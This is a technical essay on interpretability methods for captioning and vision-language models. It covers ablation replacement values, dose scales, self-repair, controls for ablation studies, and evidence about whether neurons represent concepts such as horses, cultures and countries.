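A hypothetical horse neuron has an activation of 3.0 on a photograph of a horse and a mean activation of 1.5 over the dataset. Setting it to zero removes 3.0 units of its output vector, including whatever it adds on nearly every picture. Setting it to the mean removes the 1.5 units by which its activation on this picture exceeds the average. If its activation on a photograph of a kitchen is 1.2, copying that value removes 1.8 units and leaves what the neuron would contribute for the kitchen.

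The choice between zeroing a neuron and replacing its activation with the mean matters even more for neurons that aren't specific to horses. A neuron with an activation of about 2.0 on every picture may help the model write any caption. Zeroing it can damage the caption of the horse, which makes the neuron look important for horses. Mean replacement changes almost nothing, which is the correct result when testing for an effect specific to horses.

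*Circuit Breaking* (2023) gives a more general argument for using the mean. If the rest of the model had no information about a component's value, the mean would be the best estimate, whereas zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal of its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with the mean as a check. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter.

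This objection is weaker for GPT-J's neurons than for attention heads or whole layers, because GELU keeps inactive neurons close to zero anyway. But a neuron that is active on most pictures is rarely near zero.

Replacing a neuron's value with its mean has a different weakness. A neuron that outputs 0 on nine pictures in ten and 4.0 on the tenth has a mean of 0.4, a value it may never take. Copying the value from another picture avoids this, but the result then depends on which picture is used. If both pictures show a horse, the ablation removes almost nothing. If the other picture shows a dog, and researchers copy the values of several hundred neurons from it, they also insert information about a dog. A change from "horse" to "dog" in the caption would then be poor evidence of what the horse neurons do.

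Sato and Takagi added noise to the original value rather than replacing it. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this partial ablation and the three replacement methods total ablation.

The choice of replacement value can change the measured effect a lot. Oskin kept only the parts of a text model that seemed to produce a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacement value was zero, but in only 3% when the values came from other inputs. The higher figure for zero is misleading, because many components of the intact model lower the logit of the word it is about to write. Zeroing those components removes this effect, so the logit can end up higher than it was in the intact model.

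The choice of replacement value doesn't always matter. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that a small Gemma model behaved almost the same whether zero or the overall mean replaced the removed values. But those values were weights, whose mean is already very close to zero, while the mean of activations may not be.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacement values on one scale. The scale requires two inputs that differ in only one way. The paper's pairs were true and false versions of the same statement, which four text models judged. For captions, the pair could be a photograph of a horse and the same photograph with the horse painted out.

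If the neuron's activation is $a$ on the original and $a'$ on its partner, the midpoint and the contrast between them are

$$m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

and replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the original and partner inputs, and a dose of −1 sets it to the partner value. A dose below −1 pushes it past the partner value.

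Suppose the horse neuron's activation is 3.0 on the original photograph and 1.0 on the version without the horse. The midpoint is 2.0 and the contrast is −2.0:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Value from another picture of a horse | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Mean over the dataset | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Value from the kitchen | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Value with the horse painted out | 1.0 | −1.0 |
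| Zero | 0 | −2.0 |

Setting the horse neuron to zero takes it well below its activation for the photograph without a horse. Measured as a dose, the overshoot is far larger for a neuron that barely responds to horses. If its activation is 2.0 with the horse and 1.9 without, zeroing it is a dose of −39, even though this changes the activation less than zeroing the horse neuron does.

Under mean replacement, the average dose is $2q-1$, where $q$ is the fraction of reference inputs of the same kind as the one tested. This is 0 for a balanced set, and −0.5 for a horse picture when a quarter of the reference pictures show horses. The dose for a single pair can be far from the average because the formula divides by the contrast, and Ahmad and colleagues found magnitudes as large as 5.1. Copying values at random from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with equal probability. With each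 of these methods, the data determine the dose, and the researcher usually doesn't know what it was.

The dose scale also led Ahmad and colleagues to a new explanation of self-repair, in which later parts of a model seem to compensate for a part that researchers removed. In each of their four models, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer. They varied the dose given to these core neurons and measured how much later units, many of them single neurons, contributed to the answer. For most units, the contribution followed a straight line:

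$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what unit $r$ contributes at dose 0, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures its response to the core neurons. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 units and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68 slopes, 52 were negative. They call units with negative slopes counterweights.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral is a counterweight. Its own contribution is −0.39 logits and its slope is −0.40, so it contributes −0.79 to the right answer in the intact model, −0.39 at dose 0, and about zero at dose −1. The neuron opposes the core signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so it opposes less when there is less signal. Someone who compared only the intact model with the model at dose 0 would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 logits and might wrongly conclude that it had begun to compensate for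 the lost signal.

If a backup switched on only when needed, its contribution would stay flat over part of the dose range and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three doses and used them to predict the contributions at doses in between. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition that existed before the ablation.

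This is good evidence for the units Ahmad and colleagues tested, but they used only one true-or-false task, read the result at a single token, and chose units whose decoded tokens related to truth or falsehood. For most units, the linear relationship holds only between −1 and +1. They also acknowledge that ablation might activate other units that were previously inactive.

Captioning raises a further problem because a photograph has no single natural counterpart for comparison. Painting out a horse would probably give a different value of $a'$ than replacing it with a cow, so the dose of the same ablation would depend on which edit was used.

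### When another neuron supplies the same word

Removing neurons one at a time and reading only the captions can make neurons that matter seem irrelevant. Suppose "horse" leads "dog" by 1.5 logits. Neurons A and B each add 1.0 to that lead, and the rest of the model reduces it by 0.5. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 0.5, so the model still writes "horse". Removing both changes the lead to −0.5, so the model writes "dog".

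Now suppose that B is in a later layer and adds another 0.8 when A is off. Removing A then lowers the lead by only 0.2:

| Neurons off | Lead of "horse" without self-repair | Lead of "horse" with self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Without self-repair, the logits correctly show that each neuron contributes 1.0, even when the caption doesn't change. With self-repair, the logits are misleading too, and A seems to contribute only 0.2. The rest of A's contribution shows up only when we remove both neurons together. This lowers the logit by 2.0, while removing each neuron separately lowers it by a total of 1.2.

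*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) documents redundancy of this kind among attention heads in models that take images. Removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B flipped some of its answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of the heads alone did not flip the answer. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect. Removing single heads still moved the logits by 0.2 to 1.7, so checking only for changed answers would have missed their contributions.

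#### How later parts make up for a loss

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) is the most systematic early study of self-repair. It defines self-repair as the change in a word's logit minus the change in the removed component's direct contribution to that logit. In the example above, that is −0.2 − (−1.0) = 0.8. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of single attention heads in several text models with the same head's output on other text. For many heads in the upper layers, later parts of the model made up for some of the loss. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

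One cause was normalisation. The model's final rescaling divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If the divisor goes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

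where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Take a word with a logit of 15 and a head that adds 0.5 to it. If removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in the divisor has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but they treat this as a rough figure. Zero replacement triggers it most reliably. For one head in a small model, it shortened the stream on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens when they used values from other text.

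Normalisation affects the choice between two words less. It enlarges all the logits by the same factor, so in this example a lead of 1.5 would grow by only 0.03. Measuring the logit of "horse" alone can therefore miss much more of a neuron's contribution than measuring the lead of "horse" over "dog".

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel what earlier components add. If a head adds 1.0 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons accounted for much of this cancellation. In Llama-7B, for example, a single neuron among the last layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a head's contribution in over 40% of cases, though which one depended on the text. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues think it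 does, and these cancelling neurons look much like the counterweights they describe.

#### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding components like B. It was tested on a well-studied behaviour of GPT-2 small, a text model that completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying. Removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, because the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

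The method measures the effect of removing each candidate from the intact model and again after the main heads are gone, then ranks the candidates by how much their effect has grown. In the horse example, removing B lowers the lead by 1.0 in the intact model and by 1.8 once A is off, from 1.3 to −0.5. Removing an irrelevant neuron has no effect either time, and removing a neuron that always adds 1.0 lowers the lead by 1.0 both times, so neither ranks as a backup.

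Gong and colleagues report a detection score of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary ablation of one head at a time. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the score fell to 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to any disturbance of that size. But the 0.94 score overstates how well the ranking separates backups from other heads, because only eight of the 141 candidates were backups and some other heads also ranked near the top. On other tasks, the ranking agreed weakly with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, with an average correlation of 0.12.

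Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues examined the same behaviour and found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line with a negative slope, so those heads were already responding before the ablation. The eight backups had a combined contribution of 0.57, so they can't all have been fully dormant.

This disagreement hardly matters for estimating what A contributes, because removing A alone underestimates it on either account. It matters more for interpreting B. If B switches on only when A is off, it is a backup for A, but if A was suppressing B all along, B's extra 0.8 only reflects the end of that suppression.

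Most of this evidence comes from text-only models and attention heads, although Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons. How strongly a captioning model compensates for lost concept neurons is unknown. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found compensation in a vision model, so it isn't limited to language models. The amount measured in one model can't be assumed to hold in another. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the remaining components offset most of the loss in a text model with 410 million parameters, but a much smaller share in one with 12 billion.

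Testing every neuron in GPT-J this way would take far too long, but Gong and colleagues also tried a gradient version of their comparison, which scored 0.938. Researchers could use it to rank the neurons for "horse", switch off the top few hundred, then rank the rest again and see which scores had grown.

### When the whole model breaks

Self-repair makes a neuron look less important than it is, but damage to the model as a whole can make it look more important. Lu and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 collapse by removing just five neurons. They got the same result by zeroing four of the numbers that feed-forward layers add to the residual stream, two of the 4,096 in layer 1 and two in layer 30. They count these numbers as neurons too, but each is a sum over all the hidden neurons in its layer, so zeroing one removes part of every neuron's output.

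They measured fluency by perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 2.2 is the uncertainty of choosing between about two equally likely tokens. These are their results for pictures of dogs:

| Part of LLaVA-1.5 damaged | Units removed | Perplexity | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.20 | 30.35 |
| Language model, hidden neurons | 5 | 8,820 | No text to score |
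| Language model, layer outputs | 4 | 14,400 | 20.26 |
| Layers joining encoder and language model | 3,500 (85%) | 5.96 | 20.95 |
| Image encoder | 17,500 (18%) | 7.30 | 21.91 |

(Their text and tables disagree about which change to the language model left it silent and which made it repeat characters. Either way, it stopped producing coherent text.)

Damage to a handful of units can destroy the text in one model. After damage to the vision parts, the models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions no longer fitted the pictures. In LLaVA-1.5, this took a large share of the units. In InstructBLIP, it took the removal of only 30 to 150 of the 9,216 units in the Q-Former, the network that links its image encoder to its language model.

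CLIPScore can't distinguish gibberish, which scores about 20, from a fluent description of something else, which scores about 21. Perplexity can, but it rises late. InstructBLIP's descriptions already contained stray tokens such as "archivi" when its perplexity had risen only modestly. Perplexity can also mislead if the damaged model scores its own text, since a model stuck in a loop may assign a high probability to the next repetition. It is safer to score the new caption with the intact model.

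A missing word is therefore limited evidence that an ablation removed a specific concept. Suppose a photograph shows a horse beside a boat, and "horse" disappears from the caption after an ablation. If the new caption is "and, and, and", the model has lost every other word as well. If it is "a man on a road", the model can still write but has lost much of its information about the picture. Only a caption like "a boat on a beach" suggests that the ablation removed something specific to the horse. A test that only checks whether "horse" is missing would count all three results as equally successful.

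Some of Pan and colleagues' noise led to gibberish, which is a clear case of general damage. The captions from the 2023 ablations stayed fluent, but some described a different scene, so checking fluency alone would not have been enough.

A comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out general damage either. Lu and colleagues found that random sets of the same size as the one that makes LLaVA-1.5 collapse had a negligible effect, so even the neurons that cause the collapse would pass that test.

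### Controls for each problem

Most of the controls reuse the original experiment with different neurons, values or measurements:

| Possible distortion | Control | Result that supports the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| The replacement value creates the effect | Repeat with the mean and with the value from the same picture without the object | The word still loses probability |
| Greedy decoding hides a contribution | Report the word's lead over its nearest rival, in logits | The lead falls even if the caption stays the same |
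| Other components make up for the loss | Remove neurons together as well as singly, and rank the rest again afterwards | The joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate ones |
| Normalisation hides the loss | Keep the divisor at its value in the intact model | The measured loss changes little |
| Any disturbance of this size would do the same | Add a change of equal size that is unrelated to the neurons' content | The word survives |
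| The neurons matter for every caption | Remove another concept's top neurons, and test the original set on other pictures | Each set mainly affects its own concept |
| The model has lost its fluency | Have the intact model score the new caption | The text is about as probable as an ordinary caption |
| The model has lost the picture | Check the other objects in the caption | They are still there |

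*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes one way to control for the size of an ablation. Instead of removing a block's output vector, researchers add a disturbance of the same length at the same position, for example a copy of the vector with its signs flipped at random. For a caption, they would add up the output vectors that an ablation removes at each patch, then disturb the residual stream there by the same amount in an unrelated direction. This is a stricter control than switching off random neurons.

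Checks for damage should also cover text unrelated to the picture. Gong and colleagues measured how much removing their selected heads changed the model's predictions on such text, and a captioning model can be tested the same way. If removing the horse neurons also makes the model worse at continuing a recipe, some of those neurons do more than represent horses.

Holding all later layers at their original outputs would prevent self-repair, since those layers could no longer compensate for a removed neuron. But a neuron at an image patch can influence the next word only through later layers, so its measured effect would be zero. Rushing and Nanda's formula would count such a neuron's whole effect as self-repair, because the neuron adds nothing directly to the word's logit. Removing neurons together avoids both problems because it leaves the later layers free to respond.

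## What the interventions show about how concepts are represented

If an ablation passes all the controls and removes only "horse" from the caption for a photograph of a horse, the ablated neurons clearly affected whether this caption mentioned the horse. But we can't tell from the caption whether they are the model's representation of a horse, because disrupting quite different mechanisms would remove the same word.

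### Four claims about a set of neurons

A claim about concept neurons can have at least four strengths, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Effect: the neurons affect the word "horse" | Changing them shifts the word's probability more than changing equally active random neurons does |
| Dependence: the word depends on them | The word disappears when they take the values they would have without the horse |
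| Specificity: they affect horses and little else | Neurons chosen on some horse pictures matter for new horse pictures and much less for pictures of cows |
| Use: the model uses them as its representation of a horse | Changing them alters everything the model does with the information that a horse is there, whatever words that involves |

A set of neurons can be specific to a concept without the model depending on it much, and vice versa. If switching off a set lowers "horse" from 90% to 80% and leaves every other word alone, the set is very specific, but the model hardly depends on it. The model does depend on a set whose removal eliminates "horse" along with every other noun, but that set isn't specific. Dependence also grows with the number of neurons removed and shrinks if self-repair makes up for the loss.

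It is hardest to show that the model uses what the neurons represent, because this takes two interventions. Removing the neurons' contribution should stop the model from using the information that the picture contains a horse. Setting the neurons to their horse-picture values while the model processes a picture of a cow should make it answer questions about the cow as if it were a horse.

### Three ways to lose the word

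The neurons may detect horses in images, becoming active when the vector for an image patch represents a horse. Later layers would then turn that activity into a word, a fact or whatever else the text requires.

The neurons may instead promote the word "horse" regardless of the context. Such neurons would be just as active when GPT-J finishes a sentence about a jockey, and would even be active in the proverb "Never look a gift horse in the mouth", which is not about horses.

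Each neuron may instead carry a small part of many concepts, with "horse" represented by a pattern across thousands of neurons. Some might respond to hooves, some to large animals and some to things people ride. Switching off several hundred of them would then distort the pattern until it matched "cow" or "zebra" better than "horse".

All three explanations predict a caption without a horse. They differ on other tests:

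| Test with the neurons off | Horse detector | Word promoter | Part of a spread-out code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jockey climbed onto his", with no picture | "horse" survives | "horse" becomes less likely | "horse" becomes somewhat less likely, as do related words |
| "Never look a gift", with no picture | "horse" survives | "horse" becomes less likely | "horse" mostly survives |
| A horse picture with a caption in French | "cheval" becomes less likely | "cheval" survives | "cheval" becomes somewhat less likely |
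| A horse picture and "To ride this animal, you need a" | "saddle" becomes less likely | "saddle" survives | "saddle" becomes somewhat less likely, and so do facts about similar animals |

An English synonym such as "steed" should behave like "cheval".

One output vector can favour several words, so a neuron that only promotes words might promote "cheval" and "saddle" along with "horse". Switching off such neurons would then lower the logit for "saddle" too. Adding up their contribution scores for "saddle" gives a rough estimate of how much of this drop comes from promotion alone. If the logit drops by much more than the estimate, the neurons were doing more than promoting the word.

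The position of the ablation also helps distinguish a detector from a promoter. Switching neurons off only at the image patches should disable a horse detector, which acts there, but not a word promoter, which acts where the model generates the caption. Schwettmann and colleagues don't specify where they switched neurons off, but they ranked them by their activity at the patches, where a neuron has no direct effect on the next word. This counts against the simplest version of the promoter explanation. It leaves open a subtler version, in which the neuron's output at the patch encodes something close to the word "horse" and attention copies it to the caption.

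### Why GPT-J suits a test without pictures

The 2023 captioner is unusually well suited to text-only tests because its language model, GPT-J, stayed frozen. Its horse neurons must already have had some function in text, though it may differ from their function in captions. In LLaVA, training on images also changed the language model, so a neuron may have acquired a purely visual function that text-only tests would not reveal.

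To run the test, researchers would select neurons using pictures of horses, then study the same neurons on text alone. They would record how active the neurons are on passages about horses and on other passages. They would then switch the neurons off and measure how far the logit of "horse" falls relative to those of the closest competing tokens. Neurons selected using pictures of bridges would serve as a control.

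The choice of text matters because GPT-J can predict "horse" after "The jockey climbed onto his" just from how often "jockey" and "horse" occur together. To match a photograph more closely, the text should describe the animal without naming it or any obvious companion, as in "It has four legs, hooves and a long mane. It is a". The model then has to infer the name from the animal's properties, as it does with a picture.

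If the neurons were active on this description and "horse" became less likely without them, the photograph would be activating a mechanism that GPT-J had learned from text. The proverb and the saddle question could then show whether that mechanism involves the animal or just the word. If the neurons stayed inactive on text about horses, the joining layer must have learned to use them in another way. This is possible because it was trained only to produce the right caption, so it could have learned to use any neuron whose output helped. The neurons would then be horse detectors only in combination with that joining layer.

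In related work on other models, Xu and colleagues found a neuron in LLaVA-1.5 that was active for both pictures of doughnuts and the word "doughnut", and Kravets and colleagues used directions learned from text to change a dog to a cat in captions. Neither result shows that switching off a neuron found with pictures affects text. Judging specificity and use requires questions about pictures that go beyond naming an object.

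### Neurons for cultures

Specificity has its best neuron-level evidence in the ablations by Zhao and colleagues, which covered 25 cultures and 5,196 test questions. These are the average changes in accuracy with 1% of the language model's neurons off, in percentage points:

| Model | Questions about the same culture | Questions about other cultures | Random 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
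| Pangea-7B | −4.3 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

In the first two models, the loss is six to nine times as large for the neurons' own culture as for the others. In LLaVA it is only about twice as large, and it is within a point of the loss for the random set. Zhao and colleagues describe LLaVA as resistant to specific targeting.

Testing on other cultures is essential for showing that neurons are specific to one culture. When neurons were chosen by another method, which favours those with uneven activity across cultures, LLaVA lost 4.43 points on the neurons' own culture, three times the loss in the table. But it also lost 4.44 points on the other cultures, so the damage was not specific to that culture.

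Even the specific effects are small. Qwen answered about 60% of the questions correctly for a typical culture, so a loss of 5.5 points leaves most of its correct answers intact. The loss in accuracy slightly understates the disruption, because some wrong answers may have become right. Qwen changed 12.6% of its answers, compared with 4.3% when the neurons belonged to another culture. A net loss of 5.5 points with 12.6% of answers changed means that between 5.5% and 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong. So the neurons are fairly specific, but most of the model's knowledge about a culture doesn't depend on them.

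These questions come closer than captions do to testing whether the model can use a concept. The question about tilgul, a sesame sweet, asks when people eat the food in the picture, without naming it. To answer, the model has to recognise the sweet and connect it to a festival, but it doesn't have to name it.

But the answer options contain festival names, and Zhao and colleagues counted activations on text as well as on image vectors. Some of the chosen neurons may respond to those names, so turning them off could have caused the wrong answer by disrupting how the model processes the options rather than the picture. Asking the model when people eat tilgul, without showing a photograph, would help to separate the two explanations. If it still answered correctly with the neurons off, that would indicate that they matter for recognising the sweet.

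Intervening on one culture's neurons also sometimes affects questions about another culture. Switching off the neurons for Egypt, for example, markedly affected questions from the Oromo part of the Ethiopian set. We would expect this overlap if related concepts share part of their representation.

### Asking about the capital instead of the country

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) tests most directly whether a model uses its representation of a concept. Huang and Wang showed Qwen3-VL-8B the national flags of 50 countries and asked which country a flag represents, or what that country's capital is. While the model processed one flag, they changed its internal state to resemble its state for another flag. If the model's answer about the capital changed along with the country's name, it must have drawn on what they altered, whereas a change in the name alone would mean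 they had altered only a word.

The researchers edited directions in the residual stream, not neurons. At each layer, they estimated how a small change to the residual stream affects the model's final output on average. They used this estimate to find, for each word in the vocabulary, the direction that most raises its score. A country can then be described by the direction for its name or by a set of such directions.

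In a test with the Canadian flag, Huang and Wang swapped the components of the model's internal state along the directions for "Canada" and "Australia". The model then called the country Australia but still gave Ottawa as its capital. When they replaced the components along 25 directions for each country, the model's answer for the capital also changed to Canberra.

After the swap, the model used a new name but inferred nothing from it, as the word-promoter explanation predicts. Someone who asked only for the country would have thought both edits changed the concept equally well. Captions have the same limitation, because a caption with "monkey" in place of "cat" shows only what the model calls the animal.

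The method behind the second edit, replacement, works as follows. Let $h_s$ be the state for the Canadian flag and $h_t$ the state for the Australian flag, with the same question. If $P$ picks out the part of a state that lies along the chosen directions, the new state is

$$h' = (I-P)\,h_s + P\,h_t$$

Everything outside the chosen directions still comes from the Canadian flag. Huang and Wang did this in all layers of the language model, and the result depended on how they had chosen the directions:

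| Directions replaced | Country answers that changed to the target | Capital answers that changed to the target |
|---|---|---|
| All word forms, about eight per country | Nearly all | Fewer than half |
| Five chosen from the model's state | Nearly all | Nearly all |

The word forms include different spellings, "Canadian", and the name in other languages. The researchers chose directions from the state by isolating the part that distinguished one flag's state from the other flags' states, then finding the words whose directions best reconstructed that part. For Canada, a set of 25 words chosen this way includes "maple" as well as "Canada". The state evidently contains more about the country than its names, and the answer about the capital depends on some of that other information.

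The method of intervention mattered as much as the choice of directions. When Huang and Wang removed the Canadian component and added a fixed amount of the average Australian direction, the success rate fell for both questions as they used more directions. This method suppressed the old capital even more than replacement did, but it also made the new capital less likely. It is therefore easier to make a model lose one concept than to make it adopt another.

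The results probably overstate how well replacement works. The state for the Australian flag comes from a run in which the model is about to answer "Canberra", and the replacement copies values from that run in every layer, including those where the answer has already formed. The researchers excluded words for the capital when they chose the directions, but part of the answer can still be copied because the directions aren't at right angles. If the directions for "Australia" and "Canberra" had a cosine of 0.5, copying the component along "Australia" would also copy $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of the state's component along "Canberra". With many directions, the share could be larger.

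One could control for this by copying the values from a run with a different question, such as one about the colours of the Australian flag. If the capital still changed to Canberra, the model must have derived it from information about the country.

#### Enough to give the answer, but rarely necessary

Huang and Wang also tested whether the country directions are sufficient and necessary for the model to give the correct capital. They copied components along these directions between a run on the flag and a run on a plain grey image. To test sufficiency, they copied the flag components into the grey run, which restored the correct capital in about 85% of cases with up to 35 directions for the country. To test necessity, they copied the grey components into the flag run, which made the capital wrong in only a small minority of cases. The components were both sufficient and necessary in 15%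 of cases.

So the model can use these components to find the capital, but it usually doesn't need them. It may also get from the flag to the capital in other ways, perhaps through directions outside the set or a direct association between the flag and the city. Ablation alone can therefore mislead, since an experiment that only removed the components would have missed most of their role.

Across nine models from three families, removing 25 directions disrupted a smaller share of answers about capitals in larger models. Larger models may store the same information in more places. But their internal states also have more dimensions, so removing 25 directions took out a smaller share of each state.

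Other questions gave similar results. Replacing Ireland with Tunisia in the same way changed the model's answer for the capital from Dublin to Tunis and for the currency code from EUR to TND, but its answers for the internet domain and calling code were not Tunisia's. Some longer chains also worked. After a change from Canada to Greece, the model correctly named Attica as the region containing the capital, but after a change from Denmark to Jamaica, it gave Singapore's airport code instead of Kingston's.

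This is good evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B uses a shared description of the country to answer different questions, but not that particular neurons hold that description, because a direction in the residual stream can receive contributions from attention and from thousands of neurons in many layers.

### Word patterns or knowledge

Researchers who study facts in text models disagree about what neurons store. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons". When they switched these off, the right answer became less likely and other words changed little. The evidence for concept neurons in captioning models closely resembles this result.

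In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object that such neurons hold patterns of word use. They applied the same search to grammar and found that it worked just as well. In BERT, a text model that fills gaps in sentences, one neuron in layer 9 supported the plural words "these" and "those", and one in layer 10 supported "this" and "that". When they switched off the plural neuron, "two", "both" and "several" also became less likely, though the search had not used any of these words.

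So did "scattered", which usually comes before plural nouns but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this to show that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, not a rule of grammar.

This evidence is ambiguous because scattered things are usually many things, so either a neuron for the idea of "more than one" or a neuron for word patterns would support "scattered". The effect also extends to "two" and "both", which wouldn't happen if the neuron were tied to a single word. The plural neuron seems to do more than promote particular words, even if what it represents doesn't match a grammatical category.

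Their evidence against the model's dependence on these neurons is stronger. Switching off the grammar neurons changed the probabilities but reversed the model's choice between a right and a wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which neuron edits achieved the intended change in only 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

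#### Edits that don't carry over

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one feed-forward layer to replace a fact. ROME almost always succeeds on the sentence it targets, with success rates above 96% in both models they tested, but the change often goes no further:

| Edit | Changed as intended | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada becomes Rome | "The capital of Canada is" leads to "Rome" | "Rome is the capital of" still leads to "Italy" |
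| A lawyer treats toothache | "To treat my toothache, I should see a" leads to "lawyer" | With "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", the answer is still a dentist |

Niu and colleagues argue that ROME, a method for editing facts in language models, changes an association between particular words. They reason roughly that if someone learned that Canada's capital was Rome but still thought Rome was the capital only of Italy, we would say they hadn't understood what they learned. Their tests with more examples also gave much lower scores for synonyms and reversed facts than for the edited sentence.

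Both tests would be easy to apply to captions. After the edit that turned a cat into a monkey, one could ask the model whether the animal in the picture is a primate, or have it describe the picture in French. If the answer was no, or the French description still used "chat", the edit would have changed only an English word, as seems to have happened with "a white food".

The failures show that ROME doesn't install a concept, but the neurons it modifies may still have been involved in representing one. ROME adds a new association without removing everything the model knew about toothache, so the old knowledge can still produce "dentist". The failure with "Rome is the capital of" may also reflect how the model stores facts in general. If it uses different weights for "the capital of Canada" and "Ottawa is the capital of", a local edit to the weights for one won't change the other, even if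 the edited weights do hold the fact.

### A successful edit need not show where something is

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J to test whether changing a model's output by editing a layer shows that the layer held the relevant information.

They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. To trace "The Space Needle is in the city of Seattle", one adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Then one restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers at one position and measures how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most presumably carried the fact.

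They then used ROME to replace the same facts, editing one layer at a time. Edits did not work best in the layers that tracing had identified, although they should have if a fact is easiest to change where it is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

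The average success score for edits was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. ROME could change facts even when tracing had located them in quite different layers. So if an edit to an early layer of GPT-J makes it write "monkey", this is weak evidence that the layer held the concept of a cat. Much the same is true of Pan and colleagues' edits to single neurons. To show that the choice of neurons mattered, one would have to make the same edit to neurons with equal activations but low scores for "cat" and find that it worked less well, perhaps on new pictures of cats.

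This objection has less force against ablation. An edit can write something new into a layer that had no previous role, but zeroing a neuron can only remove what it was contributing. Hase and colleagues also studied erasing and amplifying facts, and tracing didn't predict success there either. It predicted success in only one of their four variants, where the edit had to restore the right answer from a noisy input, as tracing itself does. But they erased facts by editing the weights of a chosen layer, and didn't rank or switch off individual neurons.

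### What neuron-level findings can still claim

Defenders of neuron-level findings can accept much of this by claiming less. Zhao and colleagues call their neurons culture-sensitive but say the term doesn't imply that the neurons are dedicated only to culture. They conclude that models encode cultural knowledge locally, at least in part. A loss of 5.5 points for one culture and 0.6 for the others supports that conclusion, even if most of the knowledge is elsewhere. Hase and colleagues likewise still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information, but they object to using it to choose where to edit.

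The same defence applies to the low success rates that Niu and colleagues report. A few neurons can contribute to an answer even if changing them doesn't reverse it, just as a caption can keep the word "cake" after the word's probability has fallen by 80%. An intervention that leaves the answer unchanged is evidence that the answer doesn't depend on those neurons, but not that they have no effect on it.

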